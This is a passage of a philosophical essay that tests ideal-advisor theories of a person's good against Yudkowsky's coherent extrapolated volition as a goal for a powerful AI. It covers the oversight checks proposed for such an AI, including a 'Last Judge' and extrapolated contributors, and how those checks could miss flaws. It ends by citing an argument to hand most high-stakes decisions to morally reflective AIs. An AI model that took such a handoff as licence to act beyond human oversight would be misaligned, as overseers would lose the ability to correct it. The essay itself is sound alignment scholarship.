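In her other argument, Rosati grants that A+ is possible and asks why A should care what A+ wants. She holds that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. In Norlin's example, someone freely points out her friends' faults. Her idealized self needs empathy to understand how much this hurts them. But if she has no empathy herself, she may not care what an empathetic version of her wants. Norlin compares her to a chocolate-hater, who needn't order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of herself wants her to.

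The comparison is a little unfair to the advice model, since an advisor who knows A hates chocolate would hardly want A to eat the pie. The case of the friends is harder to answer, because the advisor's empathy shapes what she wants A to do.

This objection is about authority and is mostly separate from the conditional fallacy, since it would apply even if the idealization distorted nothing. But Shemmer reports that Rosati also worried that so much change might give the idealized self, A+, repugnant traits, and advice that came from those traits would be a case of the conditional fallacy. Rosati was not sure how far the argument went. She allowed that A+ could have authority if A+'s point of view addressed the concerns that made us seek better information.

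She also argued that the theory ties people to their current motivations and so can't tell them what kind of person to become. Beaulieu (1997) replied that those motivations include a person's ideals, so A+ can take them into account. Sobel later replied that nobody finds it alienating to ask locals which restaurants are good, even though the answer may lead them to want something new. The comparison is weaker for an advisor who has lived a thousand lives, because such an advisor is much less like a helpful local.

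### Doing without A+, or with less information

If A+ causes these problems, we could instead define a person's good by the desires they already have. Mark Murphy defended such a theory in 1999. Idealization can't introduce the conditional fallacy into this theory, because the theory doesn't involve a changed version of A. Murphy also observed that Sobel's and Rosati's criticisms target full information, so a theory with a more modest requirement might escape them.

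In 1996, Donald Hubin proposed counting only what people actually want for its own sake. If you get what you thought you wanted and are disappointed, that is a sign you never wanted it for its own sake. This handles the bleach case. But Sobel describes someone who has no desire for pineapple but would love it if they tried it. We could say they already want pleasant tastes, though it is harder to find an existing desire behind every good that would surprise someone.

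David Enoch argued in 2005 that people who base value on desire have no good reason to idealize those desires. We check a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, there would be nothing to correct. Similarly, he argued, if A's desires make things good for A, there is no reason to improve them.

Sobel answered that the purpose of the information is to show A what the options are really like. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, a careful tester would have them clean their palate between flavours, keep them equally hungry and vary the order. The tester needn't have any view about which flavour the person should prefer. A desire based on a false picture of something is also, in a sense, a desire for the thing as imagined, not as it is.

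This is a convincing answer to Enoch, but it makes Sobel's own earlier objections more serious. He now justifies idealization because it promises what Sidgwick called a "perfect forecast" of each option, but the case of the first kisses suggests that nobody could have one. Sobel acknowledged that this would damage the theory, though he still thought informed-desire accounts were the most plausible available. He noted that Lewis required only accurate imagination, not knowledge of every fact. That makes A+ less extreme, but the case of the first kisses still applies because it concerns what a person can imagine.

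Don Loeb, who criticized full-information theories in 1995, accepted that informed desires avoid many of the faults of actual ones. Informed desires seem authoritative in everyday cases partly because someone who learns a fact or two is still recognizably the same person. But Loeb thought a fully informed counterpart would be so different from A that it is hard to see how the counterpart's wishes, even those for A, could bear on A's good.

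Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, accepts much of this. He distinguishes the preferences people actually have, those they can form from accurate information and careful judgement, and the ideal ones they would have with complete information and unlimited mental powers. He defends theories based on the second kind but calls the ideal version "untenable", so his defence doesn't extend to A+.

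Fumagalli holds that how much information a person needs can vary with the person and the choice. This is sensible in practice, but it does not explain what makes a given amount enough. Loeb had raised a similar problem with limiting the relevant facts to those established by the science of a person's own day, since what is good for someone would then depend implausibly on when they lived.

Requiring less information also makes interference rarer, but doesn't rule it out. Fumagalli holds that welfare consists in satisfying informed preferences, and that satisfying them isn't just evidence of welfare, so even rare exceptions matter. Emma is an exception because she can't form a considered preference for the pill that would cure her.

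## Coherent extrapolated volition and the condition of the people extrapolated

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) addresses the practical problem of what goal to give an AI powerful enough to remake the world, whereas philosophers who define a person's good by the wishes of an idealized self are trying to get a concept right. Yudkowsky didn't think anyone, himself included, was wise enough to list what is good. He proposed that the AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were and "had grown up farther together", and should act where those wishes agree. He meant this goal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), as a starting point that the extrapolated wishes could replace with something better.

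Yudkowsky's simplest example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is inside, when it is actually in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is for box A but his volition is for box B, because he would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was. Most questions require imagining a bigger change than learning one fact. If Fred were a hunter-gatherer who had never heard of AI, and we wanted his view on how to design one, we would have to imagine him after years of study. The AI would approximate an ideal that Yudkowsky described as a set of upgrades to each person's mind, such as new knowledge, a year of sitting and thinking, or fifty years of growing up.

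### Whom the extrapolated people are choosing for

CEV has the form of the example model if the AI predicts what the upgraded people would want for themselves, and the form of the advice model if it predicts what they would want done for people as they are now. In the first form, it fails in the cinema case, where A+ already knows the session times.

The 2004 paper doesn't make clear which of these Yudkowsky meant. The example of Fred's boxes fits both, since a Fred who knows where the diamond is would choose box B for himself and for his ignorant self. Some passages lean towards choosing for people as they are. For example, Yudkowsky imagined that our very distant future selves might attach huge value to cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. He thought this might be a poor reason to push present-day humans into filling their lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop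 anyone destroying the cheesecakes we have. Here he is considering what to do for present-day people, though he still gives the distant selves' own tastes some weight.

His later account is clearer. According to the Arbital article *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the AI would do what existing people would want it to do if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast as it does and understood themselves perfectly. Since the AI acts in our world, this is close to the advice model. In one example, somebody prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. One suggestion for helping this person is to work out what they would ask others to do for them after learning about circular preferences. The wording leaves open whether the pizza is for someone who still has those preferences, but the advice reading is the natural one, and it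 makes CEV a better proposal.

Whether the extrapolated people are choosing for their own world or for ours would affect what the AI does. Yudkowsky guessed that a good future would run on a small set of background rules that people could learn in a reasonable time. He left this guess out of the AI's starting instructions, partly because it might be wrong, and required that a decent extrapolation be able to arrive at such rules by itself. People who think as fast as the AI could cope with a rulebook of any length, so they would have little reason to keep it short if they were choosing for their own world. To arrive at the rules Yudkowsky had in mind, they would have to be choosing for ours.

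### Estimating a person's good

Muehlhauser and Williamson pointed out that extrapolating humanity's wishes might require extrapolating individuals' wishes first. They called an individual's extrapolated wishes personal CEV, and noted that it closely resembles an ideal-advisor theory. But they argued that the two have different purposes. An ideal-advisor theory defines what is good for a person, so it has to give a plausible answer in every case. Personal CEV is meant to help an AI find out what is good for a person with reasonable accuracy, so it may still be useful if it is occasionally wrong.

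This is a good answer to someone who merely points out that counterexamples exist, but how much it helps depends on the kind of errors involved. Random errors tend to cancel out over many cases, whereas the conditional fallacy produces errthat lean in one direction. Suppose a town wanted to know how many pairs of reading glasses its residents needed, and surveyed them after giving everyone perfect eyesight. The answer would be none, however many residents it surveyed. On the example model, extrapolation likewise misses any need that comes from a person's limits, including the need for information, simple rules or time to calm down. An AI that overlooked those needs would be wrong about much of everyday life.

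The errors should be rarer on the advice model, because A+ can see A's limits. They still arise when A+'s own condition affects what A+ wants for A, for example when A+ thinks A would be better off dead.

Yudkowsky can't rely entirely on the distinction between defining and estimating. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* equates what is right, for a given person at a given moment, with the result of extrapolating that person's mind. It lists Railton's ideal-advisor theory among the view's closest relatives. The AI's calculation would still only estimate the result of the ideal extrapolation. But if that extrapolation itself distorts a person's needs, the standard is wrong too, and a more accurate calculation won't help.

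The same article guards against a related mistake. If you imagine taking a pill that makes you want to kill people, you shouldn't conclude that killing would then be right, because "right" refers to the extrapolation of your actual mind, not the drugged one. This safeguard specifies which mind the extrapolation starts from. But the extrapolation then changes that mind a great deal, and the safeguard doesn't specify which effects of those changes to trust.

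An estimate is also safer if somebody can check it. Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", one person who would review the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. He expected that even a very good future would contain something to horrify us, much as the America of 2000 would have horrified many people in 1800. A horrified judge could be reacting to moral progress or to a fault in the extrapolation, and might find it hard to tell which. A missing protection would be even harder to spot, because the outcome may not look horrifying at all. The later Arbital account adds another check, in which extrapolated versions of the project's contributors approve or reject the result for everyone. But extrapolation would have changed them too, so they could overlook the same missing protection.

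### A parliament of selves

Muehlhauser and Williamson adapted an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom to show that the strength of Sobel's objections depends on how the extrapolation works. The AI simulates many versions of a person, starting from different times in the person's life and developing along different paths. Some of these versions form a parliament, where they vote and trade with one another.

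The parliament answers the "too many voices" objection by providing a way to combine the voices. It also avoids the objections about memory and madness, because it doesn't use the amnesia procedure. The drawback is that no member has the experience to compare their own life with all the others. Muehlhauser and Williamson accepted this for an estimate but allowed that it might be fatal to a definition. They also warned that if most of a person's possible paths led to insanity, choosing members at random could produce "a vote by the mad".

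A commenter on their article asked why a parliament should settle conflicts within one person, when nobody accepts it as the final answer to conflicts between people. The bargaining rules also matter. In a note added to the Arbital account in 2023, Yudkowsky credited Thomas Cederborg with a serious objection to Bostrom's original version, in which a randomly chosen member becomes dictator if negotiations fail. Suppose that 1 percent of members want to create a hell for everybody else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Removing a 1 percent chance of hell is then worth as much to the others as heaven, so the 1 percent can demand almost everything. Yudkowsky agreed that this rules out starting from a random dictator. Cederborg's objection concerned a parliament of different people, but a few hostile selves could exploit a personal parliament in the same way.

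Muehlhauser and Williamson conceded that the parliament may not answer Sobel's remaining objection, that the idealized self might think A better off dead. Adding members wouldn't help, because if they are all equally idealized, they may all look down on A's life. Another commenter thought the objection confused, since an advisor who found A's life so limited should recommend raising A to the advisor's own level. That is better advice than death, and an AI able to extrapolate A might be able to carry it out. But it could reflect a milder form of the same bias, since selves who judge A's life by comparison with their own may want A to become like them whether or not A would benefit.

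### Correcting the beliefs and keeping the person

Yudkowsky, commenting on the article, described a procedure that deals with several of these problems. He wanted something that an AI could actually compute or approximate. Telling a chess program to make "good moves" is useless, he said, but once you define winning precisely, the program can search for moves that lead there. The procedure for people goes roughly as follows:

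1. The AI observes a person and builds a model that predicts their decisions. If the model is accurate, it predicts that the person will drink the bleach.
2. The AI separates what the person values for its own sake from what the person believes about the world.
3. It replaces those beliefs with its own, more accurate ones and runs the model again. The model now chooses water.
4. It gives this corrected model an accurate copy of the original one, so that it can predict how the actual person would feel and react.

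The last step does the most to avoid the conditional fallacy. Because the corrected model has a copy of the original model, it can tell that the actual person doesn't know when the film starts, and so would want them to look it up. This step turns the advice model into a method. It also helps with the "better off dead" objection, because the corrected model can predict how much the actual person would enjoy an improvement in their life.

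The method depends on step 2, but it may not be possible to separate values from beliefs cleanly. Yudkowsky expected an accurate model of human decisions to be very messy, and doubted that changing a few beliefs would be enough to get coherent advice from it. Muehlhauser and Helm surveyed evidence from the psychology of motivation, moral psychology and neuroeconomics, and concluded that human values are complex and hard to specify. This makes a clean separation unlikely, though it doesn't prove that values and beliefs are inseparable.

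If the AI models someone who wants to read a detective novel, but replaces their beliefs with its own, the modelled reader will know who the murderer is and may lose interest in the book. This does no harm if the AI has already recorded that the reader enjoys finding things out, because it can then hand over the book without revealing the murderer. But if it infers the reader's values from what the corrected model chooses, the wish to read the novel will have disappeared before the AI can record it. Similarly, if A wishes never to be "stupider than I was", the AI has to record A's original level of intelligence as the standard before it changes anything.

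Other values depend on beliefs more deeply. A man might be devoted to his wife partly because he thinks she gave up a career for him. If he learned that she had been about to lose her job anyway, his devotion might fade or survive, perhaps depending on how he found out. In such a case, it is hard to separate the value from the mistaken belief.

Yudkowsky's own example was heroin. If he were addicted, he would think heroin a wonderful idea, and he didn't want that predicted craving to count as a reason to give him any. He therefore wanted the AI to use his present values to judge his possible future experiences, including the experience of having new desires. This gives the right answer about heroin. But people also acquire tastes that they are glad of, and an AI that distinguishes an acquired taste from an addiction already relies on some view of which changes are good. The Arbital account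 of CEV acknowledges that even "know more" seems to be a value-laden term. The companion article makes a similar point about arguments, since the extrapolation has to exclude things that change a person's mind without giving them a reason, such as a rotating pattern that hacks the brain.

The procedure therefore works best when someone is wrong about a plain fact, as with the bleach. Yudkowsky's 2004 paper contains a way to be more careful elsewhere. He used "distance" for how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. At short distance, the person would readily agree, and at long distance, they would find the wish incomprehensible. Yudkowsky suggested that distance should weaken an instruction to do something much more than a warning against it. This would limit the harm from strange positive advice, but it wouldn't restore a wish that extrapolation had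 removed. (In the same paper he reclassified these rules as possible features of a good future, which might or might not belong in the AI's starting instructions.)

### Extrapolating everyone together

Suikkanen's argument about coercion suggests that idealizing a whole group can go wrong even if each person reasons perfectly. He was arguing against a theory of right and wrong, but CEV could have the same problem. People who had grown up farther together might have stopped bullying and cheating one another long ago, so if the AI asked how they wanted to live, they might never mention protection from bullies.

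CEV's reliance on agreement would make this kind of error harder to detect. An oddity in one person's extrapolation usually won't match anyone else's, so the AI won't act on it. But if extrapolation removes the same need from everyone, their wishes will still agree.

Southwood, in *Contractualism for Us as We Are*, offers two reasons why perfect deliberators might adopt a rule against coercion after all. First, they could change, and the rule might make it less likely that anyone would become tempted. Second, rules express what a community values, so a rule against torture expresses a view about the status of persons even where nobody would torture anyone. Suikkanen, who had seen an earlier version of these replies, asked whose values the rule is supposed to express. If they are ours, what is wrong depends on our own moral commitments, which the theory was meant to avoid. If they are the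 deliberators', we need an independent reason to think that they would want to express them. He also suggested that the deliberators could deal with the danger of change by adopting a rule that applied only if they ceased to be perfectly rational.

Southwood concedes that his original theory faces a simpler problem. Perfect deliberators would probably settle their disputes by long, inclusive and flawless discussion, and would adopt a rule requiring it. We often don't have time for that, and when we attempt it, the loudest people may get their way.

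Southwood therefore wants the deliberators to choose rules suited to us. They can't literally agree that we will live by a code, because an agreement is a decision and only we can decide how we live. But they can make a conditional decision, as you might decide now to take ibuprofen if you drink too much on Saturday. In his revised theory, the deliberators agree on the code they would live by if they had our characteristics and circumstances.

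This risks an opposite mistake, which he calls the concessional fallacy. A theory commits it by making too many allowances for how people actually are and so reaching the wrong answer. Suppose that affluent people ought to give a certain share of their income to those in dire need, and that almost none of them do. Deliberators who imagine being like us know that they wouldn't give that much. Because it seems odd to agree to something you know you won't do, they might settle on a smaller share, and the theory would then wrongly allow us to give less than we should.

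Southwood replies that the fact that we won't give the full share doesn't mean we wouldn't if we had agreed to. Agreement involves other people, and it involves taking the rule to heart. He finds Alain Robbe-Grillet's novels so dull that he would probably never finish them all on his own, but he might if he had made a pact with someone. This is fairly convincing about charity, but less so about habits such as shouting at one's spouse, which many people sincerely reject and keep falling back into. Southwood covers these lapses with further rules, such as a duty to apologize afterwards.

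CEV avoids part of this difficulty because the extrapolated people aren't agreeing to do anything themselves. The AI predicts what they would want it to do, and it isn't odd to want someone to behave better than they will. But the AI still has to decide how much of our present condition to treat as fixed. If it ignores our faults, it may plan for people who don't exist. If it treats all of them as permanent, it excludes the moral growth that Yudkowsky hoped to capture, including discovering that something we now consider normal is as bad as slavery.

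A case from Suikkanen suggests how to avoid both mistakes. Rick lies, cheats and steals, but he wants to improve, and he sees a poster for a course that promises to make him more virtuous. A theory inspired by T. M. Scanlon's contractualism compares worlds in which everybody has already accepted some moral code. If everyone in those worlds is already virtuous, nobody needs the course, so the theory can't explain why Rick ought to take it. Suikkanen's solution is to drop the assumption that everyone has accepted the code and to compare worlds that include the work of teaching it to each generation. An AI carrying out CEV could similarly consider both what people need while they are growing up and what they would want afterwards.

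Yudkowsky hoped that CEV would give humanity "a breathing space to grow up", and he feared that an AI that argued philosophy with us would do harm, because he thought we should work out our own. He also saw that extrapolating some people individually could go badly wrong. A six-month-old has no idea of becoming an adult, so extrapolating the baby's wishes alone might produce a very powerful infant. This was one of his reasons for starting from the wishes of humanity as a whole, since other people want babies to grow up. But this helps the baby only if the AI counts what those people want for the baby as it is now.

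A more recent proposal, *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), argues for giving most high-stakes decisions to AIs that consider moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result, once those AIs are aligned, coherent and well tested. Because the AI does the reflecting, nobody has to predict what a greatly altered human would want. But like that altered human, the AI would lack most human limits, and it would have to take care not to overlook the needs that come from them.
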